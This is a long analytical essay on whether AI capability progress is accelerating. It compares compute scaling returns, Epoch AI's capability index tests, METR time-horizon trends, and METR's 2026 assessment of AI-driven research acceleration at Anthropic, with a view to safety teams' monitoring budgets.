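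The argument connects accuracy to task length, but it also leaves out how much compute it takes to add a nine of accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%. If doubling the compute halved the error rate, task length would grow in proportion to compute. It would grow faster than compute only if each doubling cut the error rate by more than half. In the experiment with Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, larger models lasted for more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking. But Sinha and colleagues had at most four model sizes per family and chose not to fit a scaling law to so few.

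### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Kaplan's law covers only pre-training, the text-prediction stage. Developers of reasoning models also use compute for reinforcement learning and for longer answers. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two graphs showing that scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose with both uses of compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses those graphs to work out how much of one kind of compute gives the same improvement as a given amount of the other.

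Both graphs plot compute on a logarithmic axis, over a roughly 100-fold range. Across that range, extra compute at answering time raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, and extra reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times as much compute at answering time. Ord checked this against a later OpenAI graph, which covers a 1,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning for o1 and a further tenfold increase for o3. Over that 10,000-fold range, the score rose from about 26% to 88%.

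On either route, scores rise with the logarithm of compute, so equal gains need exponentially growing amounts of compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Ord estimates that an equivalent gain would need roughly 1,000 times as much compute at answering time, or a million times as much compute for reinforcement learning. He calls these figures an educated guess, and they combine several rough estimates.

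Ord argues that reinforcement learning produced such fast progress, despite its poor returns, because spending on it started from almost nothing. When reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, a developer can do ten times as much of it and raise the total training bill by only about 9%. When it costs as much as pre-training, which xAI's launch graph for Grok 4 suggested was already the case in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total bill by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps before these cheap gains ran out. Further progress would then have to come from longer answers, which add to the cost of every use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, also by Ord, concludes that the cost per use has to grow exponentially to keep progress on trend.

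Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer answers are often more cost-effective than more reinforcement learning for tasks that a model can already solve with enough effort. But it regards the 10,000-fold figure as shaky, because Ord took the slopes from a few points on graphs from which OpenAI had removed most of the numbers. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer method of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, so the first reasoning models may be a poor guide to what later ones can achieve.

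Epoch AI also objects that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls over time. It estimates the fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold per year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost.

I think the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ord describes the cost of reaching a new level of capability and Epoch AI describes the cost of matching an existing one. A new ability can be very expensive to use when it first appears and cheap two years later. This is a reason for safety teams to test models with a generous compute allowance. If a model needs $50,000 of compute to carry out an attack, few people will try it. At the faster of Epoch AI's rates, the same attack would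 cost $500 after two years.

Epoch AI's November 2026 figures still show the best ECI score rising by 14 points a year, so Ord's exchange rate has not yet led to a visible slowdown in overall progress. This doesn't refute him, because better data and algorithms may have compensated for it.

Newer evidence on long agent runs also points to diminishing returns. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the best score each of ten models had reached as it worked on 71 research and engineering tasks. S-shaped curves in the logarithm of running time, fitted to the early part of the runs, predicted later average scores with a typical error of 2.3 points out of 100. Between the first and last measured intervals, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9, but the share of models still improving on a typical task fell from 83% to 48%. Zheng and colleagues used these results to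 build a rule for stopping runs that were unlikely to improve, which cut running time by about a third and the score by 2% to 3%.

An evaluation team could save money by using such a rule on routine tests. The rule is riskier for tests of dangerous abilities, where one late success may matter more than the average. Short tests can also miss differences between models. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar scores early in their runs, but the scores diverged later.

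### What a tenfold rise in compute brings

To isolate the effect of compute on general capability, researchers need models that differ in compute and little else. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four sizes trained on the same data with the same algorithms. It fitted the line

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $C_m$ is a model's capability, $F_m$ is its training compute, and $b$ reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The slope $k$ came out at 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 for the three generations, with an average of 0.168.

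Those slopes are in the paper's original units and can only be roughly converted to ECI points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the current scale. In the original units they were 0.68 or 0.84 apart, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used, so one original unit is worth about 24 to 29 points. At the average slope, a tenfold rise in compute brings about 9 to 11 ECI points. Using each of the three generations' slopes separately widens the range to about 7 to 14. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher figure of about 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold rise in compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold rise. A planner could reasonably work with 7 to 15 points per tenfold rise.

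The number of points gained per tenfold rise in compute is constant here partly because the fitted equation has a constant slope. Capability looks roughly like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but four models per generation are too few to rule out a slight curve. The LLaMA models also predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning.

The result is different if capability is measured in hours. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also fitted a conversion from its capability scores to METR's time horizon. With the average slope, this conversion implies that ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 4.2, with a range of 2.8 to 5.5 across the three generations. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, reached a similar figure by comparing METR's horizons directly with estimates of training compute. Its author warned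 that the fit was loose, that compute figures for several important models were missing, and that task length tracked release date better than it tracked compute. Newer models usually have better algorithms as well as more compute, so a direct comparison probably overstates the effect of compute.

Suppose a model trained with 1 unit of compute has a time horizon of 1 hour. At 4.2 times per tenfold rise in compute, 10 units give 4.2 hours and 100 units give about 17.5. The first tenfold rise adds 3.2 hours and the second adds more than 13, but the second uses 90 extra units and the first only 9, so the gain per unit falls from 0.35 hours to 0.15. At this rate, doubling the time horizon takes about three times the compute. For each unit to add more than the last, a doubling would have to take less than twice the compute.

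Better software might change that by making the line steeper. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss at $10^{15}$ operations of training compute, and 26 times less at 30 times that scale. If developers keep finding designs whose advantage grows with scale, a chart of the best models against compute could curve upward even though each design follows a straight line.

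There is little evidence at the frontier that capability rises faster and faster with more compute. The comparison covered small training runs, and applying it to large models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The LLaMA results lean the other way, since the newest generation had the shallowest slope, though *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not explain why.

| Measure | Effect of ten times the compute | Does each tenfold rise add more than the last? | Does each extra unit of compute add more than the last? |
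|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Falls by about 11% | No, slightly less | No |
| ECI | Rises by about 7 to 15 points | No, about the same | No |
| Time horizon, in hours | Multiplies by about 3 to 5 | Yes | No |
| Score on one benchmark | Depends on the starting score | Yes at low scores, no at high ones | Only at very low scores, if at all |

No general measure of capability rises faster and faster with each extra chip. The time horizon, measured in hours, does rise faster and faster with each tenfold increase in compute. A single ability can also improve faster and faster with compute when a model is just beginning to acquire it, and this is where a safety team has most reason to fear a surprise.

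Each tenfold rise in compute adds a steady number of ECI points, but that is enough to raise scores sharply on some benchmarks. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, if one model scored 20%, a model trained with ten times the compute would score between 52% and 85%, even with no improvement in algorithms. If it scored near 85%, the developer would need a harder test before the next tenfold rise.

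## Testing whether progress has sped up over time

Capability could be rising faster each year despite diminishing returns to compute. Testing this requires choosing a measure, a start date, a set of curves to compare, and a way to tell whether a curve predicts well or only fits past data. People who chose differently have reported anything from no acceleration to a fourfold acceleration.

### How Epoch AI looked for a change of pace

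Epoch AI first tested the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for a change of pace using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a record and fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint. Of 5,000 possible dates, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared them on two standard scores that penalise extra parameters, and the bent line scored better on both. It also randomly resampled the data 2,000 times to see how much the result depended on a few models. The bent line scored better in 90% of the samples on one score and about 80% on the other. The 90% range for the speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the breakpoint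 was March 2023 to August 2024.

Those dates are odd, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, after the end of the range. The method may be responsible, because it fits two lines that have to meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, the lines can't show the jump, so the steeper one has to start earlier. Newer data from Epoch AI make this plausible. When reasoning and non-reasoning models are given separate lines, the reasoning line starts about 4.7 points above the other in September 2024. If it is extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February. A breakpoint in April 2024 is therefore compatible with a change in September.

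In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI allowed for a jump and tested more curves. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Two straight lines | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
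| Line with at most one bend | One or two straight segments | Constant, or constant at a new rate after the bend |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$ | Rises, at a rate that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
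| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

Epoch AI put the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in hours and the exponential curve means superexponential growth.

Epoch AI compared the curves by testing them on data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its error in predicting later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and measured again, repeating this until no models were left. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, tests the curves as a forecaster would use them, with only past data. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on their predictions for the following six months.

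It also repeated the test on different sets of models, such as only those that set records or only the main numbered releases from the three largest developers. It then dropped one model at a time, or a tenth of the dates, to see whether a different curve would fit best.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best across those three, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast as for the others. But several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

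That uncertainty matters more for a long budget than for a short one. Suppose progress is now 14 ECI points a year. If the pace holds, the gain is 7 points in six months and 42 in three years. If the pace increases each year by 4 points a year, the gain is 7.5 points in six months and 60 in three years. Nobody could detect the half-point difference after six months, because the uncertainty in a single model's score is several times larger.

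WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its data best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't recently trained them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The result still counts against a general speed-up, because the other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. A safety team worried about persuasion, for example, can't assume that models have sped up there too.

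### A worked example

The scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 are enough for a rough version of the test. The simplest method is to take the first and last record-setting models of each kind and divide the difference in their scores by the time between them.

| Kind of model | First model | Last model | Gain | Years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | GPT-4, March 2023: 126.19 | GPT-4.5, February 2025: 137.63 | 11.44 | 1.96 | 5.8 |
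| Reasoning | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.64 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 162.48 | 25.84 | 1.74 | 14.9 |

Epoch AI's own estimates are 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. It fits a line through all the record-setting models in each group, 10 non-reasoning and 13 reasoning, so each score affects the result less than when only the first and last are used. Using only those two slightly overstates the reasoning rate because o1-mini falls a little below the fitted line and Claude Fable 5 a little above it.

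By either method, the best reasoning models improved more than twice as fast as the best non-reasoning ones. But progress within the reasoning period shows no sign of a further speed-up. It was 14.8 points a year before GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and 14.9 after it.

Someone who says AI progress has accelerated and someone who says it has been linear since late 2024 can both be right, because the first is comparing progress before and after that date and the second is looking only at progress since then. A planner who hears "accelerating" and budgets for a pace that keeps rising would be assuming something these scores don't show.

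A simple forecast supports the same conclusion. A line drawn in August 2025 from o1-mini to GPT-5 and extended to June 2026 would have predicted a score of 162.4, almost exactly what Claude Fable 5 got. A line from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which mixes the slow period with the fast one, would have predicted 158.3. The first forecast was accurate partly by luck, since the same line was more than 2 points too high for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025.

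GPT-5 Pro also shows how easily the choice of dates can produce an acceleration from the same table. It came out two months after GPT-5 and scored only 0.3 points more. Splitting the reasoning period there instead of at GPT-5 gives 12.8 points a year before and 18.2 after, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Someone looking for a larger speed-up could also start at o1, in December 2024, and stop at GPT-5.5 Pro, in April 2026, which would give 9.5 points a year before and 21.1 after.

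The rate of progress in the slow period is less certain than in the fast one. The 90% range for GPT-4's score runs from 120.78 to 130.06, so with GPT-4.5's score held fixed, the non-reasoning rate could be from about 4 to 9 points a year. Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning trend can't be extended, and nobody knows how fast non-reasoning models would have improved if developers had kept building them at the frontier.

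### Scores since September 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is the best evidence so far that progress may no longer be linear. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend Epoch AI fitted in September, which rises 14 points a year, reaches about 168 on that date and would not reach 174 until about April 2027.

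Epoch AI also published a range around the trend that should contain the next record-setting model's score 90% of the time. For 9 November, that range runs from about 164 to 174, so Claude Fable 5.2 is right at the top. If the old trend still held, about one record in twenty would land above the range. A score this high is unusual, but one model isn't enough to show that the trend has changed, and Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point".

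Epoch AI had also just switched to a Bayesian scoring method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. GPT-6 Astra's score moved further, from 166 when Lee first broke it down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* to 169 in November. That 3-point change is half of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the trend. Tim H (2026) notes in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the logistic curve behind the index never quite reaches 100%, so perfect benchmark scores have to be trimmed, and the amount of trimming affects the results. This probably affects the strongest models most, because they get the largest number of perfect scores.

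Later models will show whether this was a one-time jump or a change of pace. After a jump, new records would follow a line parallel to the old one but about five months ahead, and a safety team would have to bring its plans forward once. If the pace has risen, new records would get further and further ahead of the old line, and the team would have to do so repeatedly.

### METR's doubling times

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most people now use a figure nearer four months. The forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days when measured with METR's first set of tasks, and 131 days, or 4.3 months, with the larger set METR adopted in January 2026.

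The change from 165 days to 131 came mainly from a change in the tasks. Both figures describe the same period, so the difference doesn't show that progress sped up. Testing for a speed-up requires comparing periods measured in the same way. Epoch AI did this with METR's older figures and found that progress became 40% faster in October 2024. The ECI showed a larger change at about the same time.

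The doubling time calculated from METR's data also depends heavily on which model comes last in the series. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 were released five days apart in November 2025, and their horizons on the older tasks were 162 and 289 minutes. Measured from GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, the doubling time is 200 days if the series ends with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 171 days if it ends with Claude Opus 4.5. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from under 2 hours to more than 20 hours.

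One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts eight doublings between GPT-4 and the last usable measurement, about 17 hours in April 2026. That is one doubling every 4.6 months, close to METR's estimate. The series then effectively stopped because it had reached the limit of what METR's old tasks could measure.

The ECI implies almost the same pace. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a rough conversion of 5 points per doubling, so 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 6 points a year means one every 10 months. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI got the conversion by comparing the ECI with METR's results.

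Progress on real work may follow a different pattern. Naam argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. But OpenAI reports rapid gains between March and October, with its agents' success rate rising from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

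A rough calculation suggests that both accounts could be right. It assumes that each group of tasks has a single typical length and that the success rate falls with length along the same kind of curve METR uses.

| Success rate | Task length, March 2026 | Task length, October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

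The agents got much better at long tasks that they had usually failed, but hardly more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are extrapolated a long way from only two groups of tasks, although the October figure agrees with Naam's estimate. They also conflict with results on METR's own tasks, where the trends at 50% and 80% success have been very similar. If the pattern holds, the right doubling time to use, like the right success rate, depends on the danger being monitored.

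### The S-curve hypothesis

An exponential curve and the early part of an S-curve look alike, so a run of steady doublings can't rule out a plateau. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as continued growth. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted the curve

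$$h(d) = \gamma \, \sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

where $h$ is the time horizon, $d$ is the release date and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The constant $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and the two $\delta$ values determine when the rise happens and how steep it is. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, came out at 6 June 2025. It was already in the past when they wrote.

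The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring in minutes makes the result depend almost entirely on the newest models. Overestimating GPT-4's 5-minute horizon by a factor of two adds about 29 to the total squared error, while the same mistake for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds about 26,000. The S-curve's lower error therefore mostly reflects its very close fit to the last few models. The S-curve also had an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the data they had fitted it to. They acknowledge this and present their work as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

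Their logistic curve, which has its inflection point in June 2025, can still be checked against later models. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so its heights at equal times before and after the inflection point add up to its ceiling. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes about six months before that point, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 162 minutes about six months after it. The curve's ceiling would therefore be roughly 200 minutes, or a little over 3 hours.

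METR had already published an estimate above the ceiling, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, before the paper appeared in February 2026, but the confidence interval was too wide to show that the ceiling had been passed. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published later that month, did show this, because even the low end of its interval, 5 hours, was above the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which capability is the product of two parts:

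$$h = \gamma_1 b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2 r(d)\bigr)$$

Here $b$ is the capability of the underlying language model and $r$ is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own S-curve, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for the underlying model and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

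This version's forecast was closer but still too low. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, a horizon of 162 minutes in November 2025 would have grown to about 4 hours by early April 2026. Even the low end of METR's range for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, was about twice that. METR's change of tasks explains little of this gap, since it raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by only about a tenth.

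There is also no sign of the plateau that was expected after July. METR's old tasks can't be used to test for one, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both set new records on the ECI in the following months, and Claude Fable 5.2 was well above trend.

The reasoning behind the model may still hold even though its predicted dates failed. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves with different start times looks exponential for a long while and then stops growing. While every curve is in its early phase, they all raise the product. Growth slows as each curve levels off and ends when the last one does. It can restart only if a new curve is added, as happened with reasoning in 2024. A long exponential record therefore doesn't guarantee that the next breakthrough will arrive in time to continue it.

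### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that progress on the AECI, its internal version of the index, had sped up by a factor of either 1.86 or 4.28, depending on which model it used to split the series. As hugobowne explains, Anthropic fits a straight line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
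|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows, but the later slope more than doubles in the second row because it covers only the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Over so short a time, the slope depends as much on the announcement date as on progress. If the slope depended on those two models alone, announcing Mythos Preview a month later would have cut the speed-up from 4.28 times to about 2.9, and announcing it a month earlier would have raised it to more than 8.

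Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI were below the model's level, so they provided little information about how far above them it was. Few results connect Anthropic's internal scores with public ones, which makes it hard to check the jump against Epoch AI's scale.

The sceptics' best argument came nine days later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. It was only 1 point above the line that Anthropic had fitted to its earlier frontier models, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. That made Mythos Preview look like a single exceptional model, about five months ahead of schedule, rather than evidence of a faster trend. Opus 4.7 also left the official speed-up unchanged, because Anthropic counts only models that set a new record. However, Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview was available to help, so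 Opus 4.7 could not show whether later models would arrive faster.

Adding more models has since brought the estimate close to the lower figure. Mowshowitz reports that it rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 once Anthropic included its latest internal models. METR's study of Anthropic put the speed-up at about 2 times, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, which covers most of the first year of reasoning models, so this would be a second acceleration on top of the one in 2024.

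The public ECI shows no clear second acceleration up to June 2026. Splitting the data in October 2025 gives a speed-up of 1.4 times, within METR's range, but splitting it two months earlier gives none. One possible explanation is that Anthropic sped up and other developers did not. Another is that the speed-up appeared first in models the public had not seen.

### Uneven releases and missing models

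Changes in how often developers release models can look like changes in how fast models improve. In Epoch AI's September data, no model beat GPT-4's score for almost a year after its release in March 2023. Six models set new records in the less than seven months between November 2025 and June 2026. If every record counts equally, a few busy months can outweigh a quiet year, both when fitting a curve and when judging its predictions.

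Epoch AI ran some of its tests on daily values to give periods without a new record their proper weight. One method carries the best score forward each day until the next record, but this turns progress into a series of steps. Drawing a straight line between records removes the steps, so more frequent releases no longer look like faster progress. Epoch AI's main conclusions held either way.

Neither method helps if important models are missing from the data. METR skips some releases, for instance. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, and Epoch AI's September scores do not include it.

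Unreleased models are a bigger gap, since Mowshowitz's case for a faster trend at Anthropic depends on them. A change in release policy can also distort the public record. If developers that used to release models three months after finishing them began to wait six, the public trend would pause for three months while progress inside the companies continued. If they then returned to the shorter wait, the trend would appear to jump.

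A developer can avoid this problem by dating each model from when its staff could first use it. That date is also more useful for monitoring internal agents, since the risk from them starts then. Outside organizations usually have only release dates, so they may notice a change of pace months after it began.

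## Why progress sped up, and whether it will last

Setting next year's monitoring budget requires an estimate of how much capabilities will grow. Extending the current trend makes sense only if whatever caused the recent speed-up will continue. The speed-up may have come from a source of gains that is running out, or from one that gets stronger as models improve. Researchers have proposed three main causes, which could all be true: developers scaled up reinforcement learning from almost nothing, some training runs were unusually large, and AI has begun to speed up AI research.

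### Three explanations and what each predicts

Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause of the change in slope that Epoch AI found in 2024, although models also began giving longer answers at about the same time. If reinforcement learning was the main cause, progress should slow, as Ord predicted, once it takes up a large share of training compute.

The drop could be steep. Suppose a developer increases its reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months, a hypothetical rate equal to a thousandfold increase in a year. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, as they did in the OpenAI graphs that Ord studied, each tenfold increase produces the same gain, so the developer gets three such gains a year. Once reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, about fivefold a year, the developer gets 0.7 of one gain a year. The yearly improvement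 from this source falls by more than three-quarters, even though spending is still rising quickly.

For this reason, the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR updated its estimates in January 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but most of 2026 has passed without a slowdown.

An unusually large training run would instead speed up progress only temporarily. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested in spring 2026 that Anthropic might have increased training compute by an exceptional amount for Claude Mythos Preview. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same model, adds that leaked information placed it in a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. A developer that increases compute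 this much gets some of its future progress early. It can't keep increasing compute at that rate, so progress should return to its earlier pace with later models.

The size of the jump fits this explanation reasonably well. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend on the AECI. If a tenfold rise in compute adds 7 to 15 points, a run with roughly 2.4 to 6.7 times the compute expected on trend would account for the whole gap. Todd also thought the result might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on the ECI.

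If AI is speeding up AI research, the extra progress should appear first at the developers with the strongest internal models, and it shouldn't require faster growth in training compute. How long the speedup lasts depends on whether each new generation of models helps researchers more than the last, because a single improvement in research tools raises the pace only once.

| Cause | Where the speed-up should appear | What should happen next |
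|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a low base | At every developer of reasoning models, from late 2024 | Slower progress as reinforcement learning takes up more of the compute |
| An unusually large training run | In one model or one family of models | A return to the old slope, starting from a higher score |
| AI speeding up AI research | In unreleased models first | A faster pace, which keeps rising if AI keeps becoming more useful |

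Outsiders can't easily separate these causes, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training or how much work their staff get done with AI. In 2026 Anthropic let METR look at both.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff studied AI research and development at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

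Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, and records of how efficient its algorithms had become. They also saw how much code staff were producing and how much the company was spending on running AI agents. They held about 15 interviews with key staff on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. According to extracts Mowshowitz published, Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

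METR found that scores on the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR's overall range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, is wider because it reflects doubts about the index as well as noise in the scores.

The result contradicted METR's expectations. Research usually gets harder as a field advances, and AI progress has relied heavily on growing compute, so a clear speed-up would normally need a large increase in some other input. Mowshowitz notes that AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

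METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was still growing, which presumably still drove much of its ordinary progress, but that growth couldn't explain why the pace had risen. This is strong evidence that large training runs were not the main cause of the speed-up over the whole year, although Mythos Preview itself could still have had more compute than the trend would suggest.

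METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts METR's estimate of AI's share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace had risen from 14 points a year to 27, for example, AI would account for about 10 of the 13 extra points. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share seems to have grown since then.

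Anthropic's staff told METR that AI had so far sped up their work mainly by assisting them, rather than by doing research on its own. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the unreleased models in the study included Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

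METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic improvement, data, or compute for training and experiments. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This may be the most useful part of the assessment for a budget covering the next year, but it is also one of the hardest for outsiders to check.

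### How far to trust the estimate

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic heavily redacted for the public version. METR acknowledges that readers of that version have to rely on its judgement more than they should. People who saw the full evidence still disagreed about it, with most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project coming to believe that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

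METR has some independence from the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

The estimate also covers only tasks with a clear goal and usually an answer that a computer can check. Such tests can overstate how useful a model is. In a separate study listed in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. If AI is improving faster at passing tests than at doing work that people would accept, a doubling on the AECI could mean a smaller speed-up in practice. METR also sees the opposite risk, because growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

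Another problem is that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, the period METR used for comparison. That would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. If the earlier pace was a fifth below normal, growth at 1.9 times that pace is only about 1.5 times normal. This matters less for a budget, because a slow baseline changes the ratio but not the number of points Anthropic's models now gain each year. It could even make the current pace more likely to last, since part of the speed-up would be a return to normal.

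The staff surveys deserve the least weight. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

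METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in a review of the company's February risk report, objecting to the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, open-source developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

### Anthropic's response

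Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to know exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the following weeks.

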